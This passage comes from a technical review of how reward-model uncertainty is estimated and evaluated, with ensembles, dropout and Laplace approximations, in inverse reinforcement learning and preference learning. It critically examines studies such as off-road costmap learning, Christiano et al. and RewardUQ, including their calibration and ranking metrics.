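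The Laplace approximation is especially prone to this problem. Its curvature comes from feature differences, so a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels, and its weight keeps its prior variance no matter how many comparisons are added. Suppose two responses have features $(3,1)$ and $(3,0)$, where the first feature describes the prompt and the second the quality of the response. With the prior variance of 1 and the hundred unanimous comparisons from the previous section, the standard deviations of the individual rewards are 3.04 and 3.00, but the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.49.

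*RewardUQ* computes one standard deviation per response for every method it compares, and builds an interval around each reward from it. It combines the top of one interval with the bottom of the other to get the highest plausible preference probability, and does the reverse to get the lowest. This allows for the worst possible covariance. In the example, intervals of one standard deviation put the preference probability between 0.06 and almost 1. With the covariance included, the range is 0.95 to 0.98. The wide interval never understates the standard deviation of the difference, provided that the individual ones are right. But it can make a method look very uncertain about a preference that the data have largely settled.

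The covariance is easy to keep. With an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, one computes the difference or return within each member or mask, then takes the standard deviation across members or masks. For a last-layer Laplace approximation, the previous section's formula for the standard deviation of a reward difference includes the covariance. Software that stores only an average and a standard deviation for each state or response loses it.

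### Comparing returns, or putting rewards in a standard form

Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels any constant added to all rewards for that prompt. Subtracting the returns of two trajectories cancels shaping if they start in the same state, end in the same state and have the same length. The lengths can differ if there is no discounting or if all trajectories run until the task ends. Each difference describes only one pair. Comparing every other response to a prompt with a single reference response gives each its own score, but uncertainty about the reference's reward then affects all the scores.

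Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward at each step. One could instead use each member's advantage function, the value of an action minus the value of the state, because shaping doesn't change it. Both members then agree completely on the walk and the shortcut. However, every member must estimate future rewards, which for demonstrations may mean solving a planning problem for each member.

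A cheaper option is to put each reward in a standard form before comparing them. EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses

$$\tilde R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The average is over an action $A$ and two states $S$ and $S'$, drawn independently from fixed distributions, with the same distribution for both states. Adding a shaping term to $R$ leaves $\tilde R$ unchanged because the potentials in the four terms cancel. Computing $\tilde R$ from $R$ is called canonicalization. EPIC then compares the canonicalized rewards by their correlation, which also ignores their scale.

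The average includes transitions that may be impossible, because $S'$ is drawn independently of the preceding state and action. The data don't determine the rewards of these transitions, so arbitrary outputs for them can affect the standardized reward of an ordinary step. The result also depends on the chosen distributions. The formula removes any added constant, even in tasks of varying length, where a constant can change which route is best.

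*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines another standard form. Among all rewards compatible with the expert's policy, it selects one by least squares, weighting states by how often the expert visits them in the long run. This weighting suits an analysis of the expert's own behaviour, but it gives little weight to states the expert rarely enters.

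Canonicalization also can't recover uncertainty that a shared regularizer has removed. If every ensemble member gives the two boxes the same reward, the members' canonicalized rewards may agree as well. When members disagree, canonicalization can remove too much of the disagreement. Rewards of 0 and 1 for the walk differ from rewards of 2 and −1 only by shaping, so any canonical form that removes shaping treats the two pairs as the same, although they lead to different choices after the landslide.

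## Experiments on control tasks and robots

Researchers can't compute the exact posterior for a robot and compare a method with it, so they usually judge an uncertainty estimate by the results of using it, such as whether a vehicle drives better or an agent learns a task from fewer labels. One such experiment used an ensemble to learn driving costs from demonstrations. Most of the others used comparisons of short clips to learn rewards.

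### Off-road driving from expert drives

In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) taught an all-terrain vehicle where to drive. They trained on about one hour of human driving and tested on another 15 minutes. A laser scanner mapped the surrounding 80 by 80 metres in half-metre cells, with 12 features per cell, including height, slope and roughness. A neural network used these features to assign each cell a cost, or negative reward.

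They trained an ensemble of 16 networks by repeating these steps:

1. Take a 7.5-second piece of a drive, with its first position as the start and its last as the goal.
2. Pick one of the 16 networks at random and compute its cost map.
3. Plan a route that keeps down both the cost of the cells it crosses and its final distance from the goal.
4. Compare the cells on the planned routes with those on the expert's, and update the chosen network with Wulfmeier and colleagues' gradient.

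The networks learn from the same drives but meet them in different orders, so this is a deep ensemble without a stated prior.

Triest and colleagues write that the maximum-entropy method should in theory give a single solution, but that in practice neural networks can reach meaningfully different ones. They also trained ensembles whose cost was linear in the features. Changing how risk-averse the vehicle was left the linear ensemble's maps almost unchanged, but changed the neural ensemble's maps on grass and slopes. This fits the earlier theoretical result that ensemble members with a linear reward tend toward the same solution, so the linear ensemble's agreement is not evidence that the drives determine the cost of grass.

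An earlier method for highway driving, by Lee and colleagues, uses a penalty to pull the cost of unvisited states toward zero. Triest and colleagues say the penalty is meant to remove artefacts where the network gets little training signal. In an ensemble, it would also remove disagreement between the members there.

### From sixteen maps to one

The vehicle needs a single map, so Triest and colleagues combine the 16 costs in each cell using conditional value at risk. For a risk level $\nu$ between 0 and 1, this is the average of the costs above the $\nu$-quantile. At $\nu=0$ it is the ordinary mean, and at $\nu=0.9$ it is the average of the highest tenth. Negative levels average the lowest costs instead, which makes the vehicle take more risk. A tenth of 16 networks is 1.6, so the most and least cautious maps depend on only one or two networks in each cell.

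Those networks can differ from cell to cell. Adding up the cautious costs of each cell can therefore give a route a higher total cost than any single network would, as with the walk and the shortcut earlier, and send the vehicle on a needless detour. Applying the risk measure to each route's total cost would avoid this, but the planner would then need all 16 maps.

The constants from the previous section can also affect the cautious map. Every route in a training problem has 75 steps, so adding a constant to every cell changes the cost of all routes equally. The drives therefore can't determine the constant, but a network with a high one could dominate the cautious map everywhere.

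### What the driving tests found

In the offline test, the researchers measured how far the planned routes were from the expert's by averaging the gap from each point on one route to the nearest point on the other. The best neural ensemble scored 1.79 and the linear one 1.85, while a hand-designed map that treats tall objects as obstacles scored 3.22. The neural ensemble's 44% improvement over the hand-designed map came from the mean of its 16 networks. The researchers didn't compare the ensemble with a single network, so this test gives no information about the spread.

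The vehicle then drove a 1.6 km course with a safety driver, who took over when it was about to hit an obstacle or had missed a waypoint by more than four metres.

| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Ensemble, bold ($\nu=-0.9$) | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Ensemble, mean ($\nu=0$) | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
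| Ensemble, cautious ($\nu=0.9$) | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The risk level changed the route sensibly. On the cautious setting, the vehicle went around patches of moderately high grass where it could, and on the bold setting it drove through taller grass. But neither setting did better than using the mean and ignoring the spread. Each setting was tested on only one pass of the course, so the difference between three and four interventions could easily be chance. Triest and colleagues say that choosing the right risk level is still an open problem.

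The networks disagreed about grass even though their training data included driving through tall grass and bushes. The cause may have been too few examples, inconsistent behavior by the drivers, or noise in training.

### Noise from the inner planning loop

In inverse reinforcement learning, a planner has to estimate how often the learner visits each state for every gradient step, which adds a source of noise that reward learning from a fixed set of comparisons lacks. Triest and colleagues use model predictive path integral control, which simulates many random variations of a plan, gives the better-scoring ones more weight, and moves the plan toward the weighted average. During training, the planner runs ten rounds with 2,048 simulated routes each. This takes about 0.3 seconds per training example, compared with 0.9 and 2.0 seconds for two earlier methods, but the estimated visits are still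 approximate.

A small example shows what such errors do to an ensemble. An expert places a vase in the centre of a table in 73% of the demonstrations and at the edge in the rest. The learner chooses the centre with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the reward difference, so the best fit is $\theta\approx1$. Suppose the planner estimates the learner's frequency from $m$ simulated attempts, and each training step changes $\theta$ by a learning rate $\alpha$ times the gap between 0.73 and that estimate. The estimate has variance $h/m$, where $h=0.73\times0.27\approx0.2$. Near the solution, a deviation shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha h$ per step while new noise enters, so its long-run variance $V$ satisfies

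$$V=(1-\alpha h)^2V+\alpha^2\frac hm,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V=\frac{\alpha}{m(2-\alpha h)}.$$

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this formula. With $m=10$, the standard deviations of $\theta$ are as follows.

| | 100 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with a flat prior | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble, learning rate 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble, learning rate 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

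With exact planning, all ensemble members would end at the same value, so all of the spread here is optimization noise. With 100 demonstrations and a learning rate of 1, the spread happens to match the posterior almost exactly, and a researcher who checked only this case would conclude that the ensemble works.

Stopping the planner early also introduces a bias. Suppose the unfinished policy responds to the reward half as strongly as it should and chooses the centre with probability $\sigma(\theta/2)$. The gradient then reaches zero at $\theta\approx2$, because the learner matches the expert there. If every member's planner stops equally early, all members agree on a reward difference that is twice the true one. If some planners get further than others, the members disagree even though they reproduce the demonstrations equally well.

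The effect is probably stronger in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's while the learner's policy is still adapting to the changing reward. One could measure how much of the noise comes from the planner by training several networks from the same starting weights on the same sequence of demonstrations, changing only the planner's random numbers. Triest and colleagues report no such test, so the planner's contribution to the disagreement about grass is unknown.

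### Few trajectories to resample

A bootstrap ensemble of demonstrations also depends on which unit of data is resampled. An hour of driving contains 480 separate windows of 7.5 seconds, but neighbouring windows show nearly the same terrain and the same driver's habits. Suppose the hour consists of ten drives of equal length, and only one of them crosses tall grass, in 20 of its windows. The chance that a network's training data contains no tall grass is 35% if we resample whole drives, but about one in a billion if we resample windows.

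Resampling drives is better justified if the drives are the independent pieces of evidence, since another driver might have treated the grass differently. But it is very coarse, because about a third of the networks learn nothing about grass and their costs for it depend on their starting weights. Triest and colleagues avoid this choice by giving every network access to all the data.

### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

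When a reward is learned from comparisons, updating it doesn't require a planner, and the learner can request comparisons where it is uncertain. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents for simulated robots and Atari games this way. People or a program compared clips one to two seconds long. Each of three reward networks learned from its own bootstrap resample of the answers, and the agent maximised the average of their normalised rewards. To choose new questions, the researchers drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most.

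They then removed parts of the method one at a time. One version kept the ensemble but asked random questions, and another asked random questions and used a single network. Comparing the full method with the first version shows how much choosing questions by disagreement helps, and comparing the two versions shows how much averaging helps. The researchers used 700 computer-generated labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each game.

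Choosing questions by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. Christiano and colleagues don't name these tasks in the text and give the results for each task only as learning curves. They call the method a crude approximation and say the ideal is to choose questions by the expected value of the answer. In later robot-arm experiments in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), disagreement helped in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

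Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training hurt performance more clearly. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so it reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover.

### Ensembles against dropout

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared ensembles and dropout directly. Their learner has a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and can't act in the environment. It selects pairs of clips from the recordings, learns a reward from preferences between them, and then trains a policy on the same recordings. The ensemble had seven networks that differed only in their random seeds. The dropout method used one network, with dropout on its last layer and 30 passes per prediction.

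Shin and colleagues found that using different seeds was enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions, and they cite Reddy and colleagues' *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) as reporting the same experience. But diversity alone doesn't show that the rewards are distributed like samples from a posterior.

They scored each possible question in two ways. Disagreement is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of networks or dropout masks that prefer the first clip. Information gain measures how much the learner should expect to learn about the reward from the answer, and is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half of the networks give a preference probability of 0.51 and half give 0.49, disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, but information gain is only 0.0002. If the probabilities are 0.99 and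 0.01, disagreement is still 0.25, but information gain is 0.64. Information gain therefore comes closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty.

The main results come from five tasks in which training on a constant or zero reward produced clearly worse policies than training on the true reward. A program answered the questions using the true reward. The scores in the table are averages over three runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

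| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | **93.5** | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | **86.4** | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | **113.7** | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Traffic merging | **110.1** | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | **158.8** | 48.5 | 65.4 |

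Ensemble disagreement performed best in three of the five tasks and beat random questions in four. Shin and colleagues conclude that it beat random questions in all five, but their results for traffic merging contradict this. Dropout beat random questions only in the small maze, and only when it chose questions by disagreement.

These results favour the ensemble, but disagreement among its networks may not be the reason. The ensemble version trains seven reward networks and the dropout version one, so the learned rewards differ in quality as well as in the questions that produced them. The dropout version also applies dropout only to the last layer, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires it before every layer of weights. Finally, the results rest on only three runs. With an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, the lead of ensemble disagreement over random questions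 in the medium maze falls from 14.8 points to 0.8.

The ranking also depends on the algorithm that turns the reward into a policy. The scores in the table come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher rewards. When Shin and colleagues switched to conservative Q-learning, a method that assigns low values to actions missing from the recordings, the small-maze score fell from 93.5 to 54.8 for ensemble disagreement and rose from 88.0 to 102.3 for dropout disagreement. They conclude that dropout does better than ensembles with this algorithm, but in the medium maze ensemble information gain scored 115.4 and dropout disagreement only 1.6.

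Six people each labelled 100 pairs for the medium maze. Random questions led to slightly higher average returns than questions chosen by ensemble disagreement (119.8 versus 117.3), while the true reward gave 134.6. Shin and colleagues suggest that choosing questions helps more when there are many to choose from. When they pooled all 600 labels, the two methods were practically equal.

### A better reward model with a worse policy

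Shin and colleagues also measured how often each reward model predicted the preferred clip in pairs it had not trained on. In the medium maze and traffic merging, they measured this after ten rounds of questions, as they did for the policy results.

| | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Dropout, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: correct predictions | 68.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
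| Medium maze: policy score | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Traffic merging: correct predictions | 84.1% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Traffic merging: policy score | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |

In both tasks, the dropout version predicted preferences best but produced the worst policy of the three. In traffic merging, random questions gave the least accurate reward model but the best policy. Dropout chose good questions as measured by prediction, and its low policy scores are only weak evidence against its uncertainty estimates. Some of the mismatch between prediction and policy may be due to chance. Held-out accuracy also counts all pairs equally, while a policy may depend on the reward of a few states, such as those around the goal.

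In many standard tasks, a policy can do well without an informative reward. On expert recordings of the running robot, training with the true reward led to a return of 468, compared with 493 for a reward of zero everywhere and 511 for a constant reward. With zero rewards, advantage-weighted regression copies the recorded actions, so it does well whenever the recordings are good. Shin and colleagues therefore restricted their main comparison to five tasks, but they tested different ensemble sizes on a hopping-robot task that they had excluded. There, ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 networks with disagreement scored 1,025, 1,116 and 1,100, all below the 1,193 from a constant reward, so these results are a poor guide to how many networks one needs.

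### Spread as a reason to explore

Disagreement between reward networks can also guide an agent's exploration. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated robot arm the average reward of three networks plus their standard deviation times a small coefficient that shrank during training. The networks started from different random weights and learned from the same comparisons in different random batches. Their outputs stayed between −1 and 1, which limited differences in scale.

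With 5,000 comparisons, the success rate for opening a drawer rose from 94% to 99% with the bonus. For unlocking a door, it rose from 66% to 80%, but with standard deviations of about 40 points over five runs. Liang and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards in more than one task. For opening a door, this distance was smaller and fell faster during training with the bonus, so the agent collected more useful comparisons, at least in that task.

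Liang and colleagues interpret a large standard deviation as a sign that the teacher has given few answers about a situation, but they don't test this. Exploration bonuses that ignore the reward networks, such as one for visiting unfamiliar states, also sped up learning, but by less. Part of the benefit may therefore come from exploring more, regardless of what guides the exploration.

*UBP2* (2026) extends the idea to planning, with separate ensembles for the reward, the environment's dynamics and the value of future states. It chooses plans with a high sum of expected return and uncertainty. In most of its tasks, it reached success earlier than methods without this optimism. Planning with all three kinds of uncertainty also did better than using only one, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward ensemble alone.

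### What task success can show

If choosing questions by disagreement repeatedly beats choosing them at random, and the reward models are otherwise the same, then the spread probably identifies some pairs whose answers are informative. Its size can still be wrong, because multiplying every spread by ten would leave the ranking unchanged and the learner would ask the same questions. Votes are even less sensitive to size, since three networks can only agree or split two to one. An exploration bonus does depend on the size of the spread, but researchers tune the bonus's multiplier, which hides the error. Size matters most in applications like the cautious cost map, where the planner weighs a high cost from one or two networks directly against the length of a detour.

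Failure is just as hard to interpret, because a good posterior can produce bad behaviour. Javed and colleagues used comparisons between demonstrations to sample a posterior over the reward weights of a few hand-chosen features. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and no demonstration entered a marked region of the table. Across the samples, the weight for that region ranged from −1 to 1, the full possible range, while the weight for the target was always strongly positive. The posterior was right to be uncertain about the region, since the demonstrations didn't cover it, and confident about the target, which they did cover. A policy trained on the average reward still spent a mean of 13.5 of 200 steps in the region, compared with 1.7 for a policy trained to also guard against the worst rewards in the posterior.

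In another task, a robot had to pick up rubbish after learning from three comparisons. It collected 1.6 pieces per test when it used the posterior's average reward and 8.4 when it used the same posterior with protection against bad outcomes, although the second figure is the best of several settings. Testing only the average reward would therefore have underrated the posterior.

A direct test of ensembles or dropout would compare the standard deviation they give for return differences with the posterior's as the number of demonstrations grows. The environment would have to be small enough to compute the posterior, for instance with Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, and the test could be repeated with a better planner or a different learning rate. None of these studies makes that comparison. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a distribution over rewards from demonstrations,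 but it uses variational inference rather than an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation. It claims only to recover a reward distribution compatible with its prior, family of distributions and other assumptions. It also leaves correlations between the rewards of different states and actions to future work, and one can't calculate the uncertainty of a return without them.

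## Tests of whether spread predicts error

A policy can fail for many reasons other than a bad uncertainty estimate, so some researchers compare the spread directly with the error of each prediction. This requires knowing the error, which can't be determined from disagreement between reward models alone. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models on the same comparisons, and the ten gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman. They treat this variance as random noise around the true reward, but some of it may come from the arbitrary constant that each model can add to its scores for all responses to a prompt. The variance also doesn't reveal mistakes that all ten models share.

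### Known probabilities and single labels

Preference data often contain only one label per pair. Suppose 60% of people would prefer response A to response B, and a model predicts 70%. Let $y$ be 1 if the labeller chose A and 0 otherwise, $p$ the true probability and $\hat p$ the prediction. The expected squared gap between label and prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat p)^2\big]=p(1-p)+(p-\hat p)^2=0.24+0.01.$$

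The first term is the labeller's randomness, which no model can remove. The second is the model's error, which makes up only 4% of the total. Telling 60% from 70% with any confidence would take about a hundred labels for this one pair.

Held-out human labels therefore allow only weaker checks. Researchers can test calibration by grouping pairs with similar predictions and checking whether the predicted probability that the first response is preferred matches the share of labels that favor it. They can also rank predictions by spread and check whether those with a smaller spread are right more often.

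An oracle labeller gets around this problem. The researchers train one reward model on all the human labels and treat its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then draw new labels from those probabilities and train the ensemble on some of them. Because they know the true probability of every label, they can calculate the error of each prediction exactly. But the oracle is itself a reward model, so it is probably easier for the ensemble to imitate than people are, and if reward models in general fail to capture something that people care about, the oracle does too.

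A process reward model predicts the probability that a partial solution to a maths problem will end in a correct answer. One can estimate the true probability without an oracle by having a language model finish the solution many times. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compares such predictions with the true success probabilities. Before recalibration, the reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. If all members of an ensemble had this bias, their spread could be small while their error was large.

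### An ensemble that judges summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles with an oracle labeller. They used human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with about 93,000 pairs for training and 51,000 for testing. They also tested on 2,284 pairs of news summaries, a kind of text absent from the training comparisons. The models had 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, very small by current standards, so the results are early evidence.

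Gleave and Irving started every ensemble member as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer. They then fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons, using the 0-or-2 bootstrap described earlier.

They first tried active learning with the real human labels. At each step, the 417-million-parameter ensemble looked at 16 random pairs and requested the label of the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing the pair:

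- the pair with a predicted probability closest to one half;
- the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most;
- the pair with the highest predicted reward according to one randomly chosen member, a method called Thompson sampling.

None of the methods for choosing pairs to label led to a significantly more accurate model than random choice over five training runs. Gleave and Irving suggest that choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near one half fails because it favours pairs that people themselves disagree about, where a label carries little information. Choosing pairs by the variance between ensemble members should avoid this problem, but it didn't help either.

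The spread might be a poor estimate of uncertainty, or all pairs in the data set might be about equally informative, in which case no rule would help. Gleave and Irving used the oracle to find out which explanation was right. They measured the spread for each pair as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, and the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction and the oracle's. They computed the rank correlation between spread and error, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

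The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, and rose modestly with model size. Bootstrapping raised it slightly, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The predicted probabilities, however, were well calibrated against human labels, and calibration improved with more data and larger models.

Gleave and Irving conclude that active learning failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor, and they suspect that the ensemble members are too similar because they all start from one pretrained model. A weak correlation between spread and error may not fully explain the failure, though. If spread and error were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, the pair with the largest spread among 16 would have an error about half a standard deviation above average. Choosing such pairs should help somewhat, unless the model learns more from pairs with smaller errors. Gleave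 and Irving also acknowledge that judging summaries is a narrow task, in which choosing pairs at random may be hard to beat.

### How high a correlation to expect

Gleave and Irving estimate that the spread explains at most 13% of the variance in error, which is the square of a correlation of 0.36. Even the spread of an exact posterior wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because a very uncertain prediction can still be right by luck, so this result is not as poor as it sounds.

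The number of members matters too. The variance across three members is a noisy estimate of the variance that an unlimited number would have. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the logarithm of this estimate has a sampling variance $n_K$ of 1.64 for $K=3$ members and 0.05 for 42. Let $V$ be how much the logarithm of the true variance differs from pair to pair, also expressed as a variance. The correlation with $K$ members is then roughly

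$$r_K=r_\infty\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+n_K}},$$

where $r_\infty$ is the correlation with unlimited members. Correlations of 0.25 and 0.36 imply that $V$ is about 1.4 and $r_\infty$ about 0.37. Gleave and Irving extrapolate from their results and suggest that thousands of members might be enough for good uncertainty estimates. If the rise comes only from less noisy variances, those extra members would add about 0.01.

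A $V$ of 1.4 means that the standard deviation typically differs between pairs by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. If the spread were exactly right, so that the error on each pair was a normal draw with that pair's standard deviation, the rank correlation between the spread and the size of the error would be only about 0.5. This calculation is rough because it treats rank correlations like correlations between logarithms and ignores the better average predictions of larger ensembles. Still, it suggests comparing 0.36 with about 0.5 instead of 1.

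The measured correlation may also overstate how well the ensemble identifies poorly learned rewards. Suppose the uncertainty about the reward difference is the same for every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation in probability is then about 0.125 at a predicted probability of 0.5, but only about 0.024 at 0.95. If the prediction misses the true reward difference by 0.5, the Kullback–Leibler error is about 0.031 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Both spread and error are therefore larger for pairs near one half, even though the ensemble provides no information about which rewards were learned well. A single network would also show which predictions are near one half, but Gleave and Irving don't report how well closeness to one half alone predicts the error.

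A more informative test would group the pairs by spread and compare the average squared error in each group with the average variance. For an exact posterior, the two averages match, apart from chance differences. A rank correlation can't show whether they match, because it stays the same if every spread is ten times too small.

### Four methods on the same data

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares more methods on much larger models, but only with held-out labels. It covers these four designs:

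- an ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen backbone;
- an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head;
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks before the final layer of a tuned language model;
- one Bayesian linear head with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required. They trained on three preference data sets with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and chose the settings on one of them, UltraFeedback. They reported results on a separate benchmark, RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

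Each method gives a response a reward $r$ and a standard deviation $u$, which define an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$, where $\beta$ here is a multiplier for the width. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and ranks the preferred response higher. The confident-false rate (CF) is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If $w$ is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly, the ranking score is

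$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w+\alpha(1-w)}-\frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w)+\alpha w}.$$

With $\alpha=0$, the score compares how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong. With $\alpha=1$, it is CT minus CF. The researchers use $\alpha=0.2$.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. With Qwen3 as the starting model, these two methods, both of which keep the language model frozen, did worse than adapters and dropout, which also adjust the language model. They did much better with Skywork as the starting model.

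The appendix of *RewardUQ* reports that starting from Skywork raised both the share of pairs ranked correctly and the confident-true rate. Larger models also tended to rank more pairs correctly, but their confident-false rate fell more slowly than their confident-true rate rose. The researchers attribute the smaller gains in ranking score at larger sizes to overconfidence.

### What the ranking score rewards

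The ranking score makes it hard to tell whether a method has better uncertainty estimates or just better rewards. As an example, four hypothetical methods each rank 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly.

| Method | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score, $\alpha=0$ | Score, $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty: every interval has zero width | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Confident on a random half | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
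| Confident on half of the correct pairs and a quarter of the wrong ones | 400 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Very wide intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha=0.2$, the method with no uncertainty scores higher than the one whose uncertainty contains information about its mistakes. If the method with no uncertainty ranked 90% of the pairs correctly, its score would rise from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of Skywork's advantage may therefore come from more accurate rewards. *RewardUQ* discusses this weakness for $\alpha=1$ and the opposite weakness, ignoring accuracy, for $\alpha=0$. It presents 0.2 as a compromise.

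The multiplier $\beta$ also complicates the comparison, because the researchers set it to 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the linear head. For a Gaussian, the interval within two standard deviations of the mean contains about 95% of the probability, and the interval within half a standard deviation contains about 38%. The linear head therefore had much narrower intervals relative to its own standard deviation, which the shortcut of leaving out the slopes, described earlier, can already make too small. Narrower intervals produce more confident predictions, both right and wrong. A fairer comparison would vary $\beta$ for each method and plot the confident-true rate against the confident-false rate.

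Checking whether two intervals overlap also ignores the covariance between the rewards. In the earlier example with a hundred unanimous comparisons, the reward difference is almost seven standard deviations from zero. With $\beta=2$, the two responses' intervals still overlap widely, so *RewardUQ* would count this prediction as unconfident. With $\beta=0.5$, the intervals are just far enough apart not to overlap, so it would count the prediction as confident.

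### Calibrated predictions with uninformative spread

To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and computes the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|f_m-\bar p_m\big|,$$

where bin $B_m$ contains $|B_m|$ of the $n$ predictions, $\bar p_m$ is their average and $f_m$ is the share of the corresponding labels that are 1. For the bounds, it takes the lowest preference probability that the two intervals allow, sorts these lower bounds into bins, and computes

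$$\mathrm{EBCE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\max\big(\bar\ell_m-f_m,\,0\big),$$

where $\bar\ell_m$ is the average lower bound in the bin. Upper bounds give the same result, because the calculation includes each pair in both orders.

The appendix gives an expected calibration error typically below 0.10 and a bound-calibration error typically below 0.04. The first limit is not very strict, because an expected calibration error of 0.10 means that predictions are off by ten percentage points on average across the bins. One exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose bound-calibration error rose sharply. The researchers suggest that larger models can be unstable because of overfitting.

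An ensemble can have a low expected calibration error even if its spread doesn't predict its error. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for each of 100 pairs, but the true probability is 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. About 70 labels will agree with the prediction, so the expected calibration error is close to zero, although every prediction is wrong by 0.2. The members of an ensemble could average 0.7 on every pair and still disagree strongly about a random selection of pairs. This disagreement wouldn't change the calibration error, because the formula uses only the average prediction.

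The bound-calibration error never penalizes intervals for being too wide, because lower bounds near zero and upper bounds near one always pass. It can also miss intervals that are much too narrow. For example, if every prediction in a bin is 0.7 with a zero-width interval, and the share of matching labels is also 0.7, the error is zero even if every true probability differs from 0.7 and so lies outside its interval. The measure detects narrow intervals only when the average prediction in the bin is also wrong.

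This explains how Gleave and Irving could find good calibration together with a weak correlation between spread and error. Positive and negative errors cancel within a calibration bin, whereas the correlation depends on telling the pairs in that bin apart. Scoring several predictions jointly, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did on other tasks, would give more information about the spread, but neither Gleave and Irving nor *RewardUQ* does this.

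### Keeping the least uncertain half

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (June 2026) tested dropout and deep ensembles on numerical ratings. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The ratings were helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF. They ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty and measured the prediction error on the least uncertain half. The naive baseline has no uncertainty estimate, so they measured its error on a random half and repeated this five times.

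They propose a rival method, UARM, which predicts quantiles of the ratings and uses held-out data to adjust the intervals so that they cover about 90% of ratings. In the table, MSE is the mean squared error, and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the ratings that the predictions explain.

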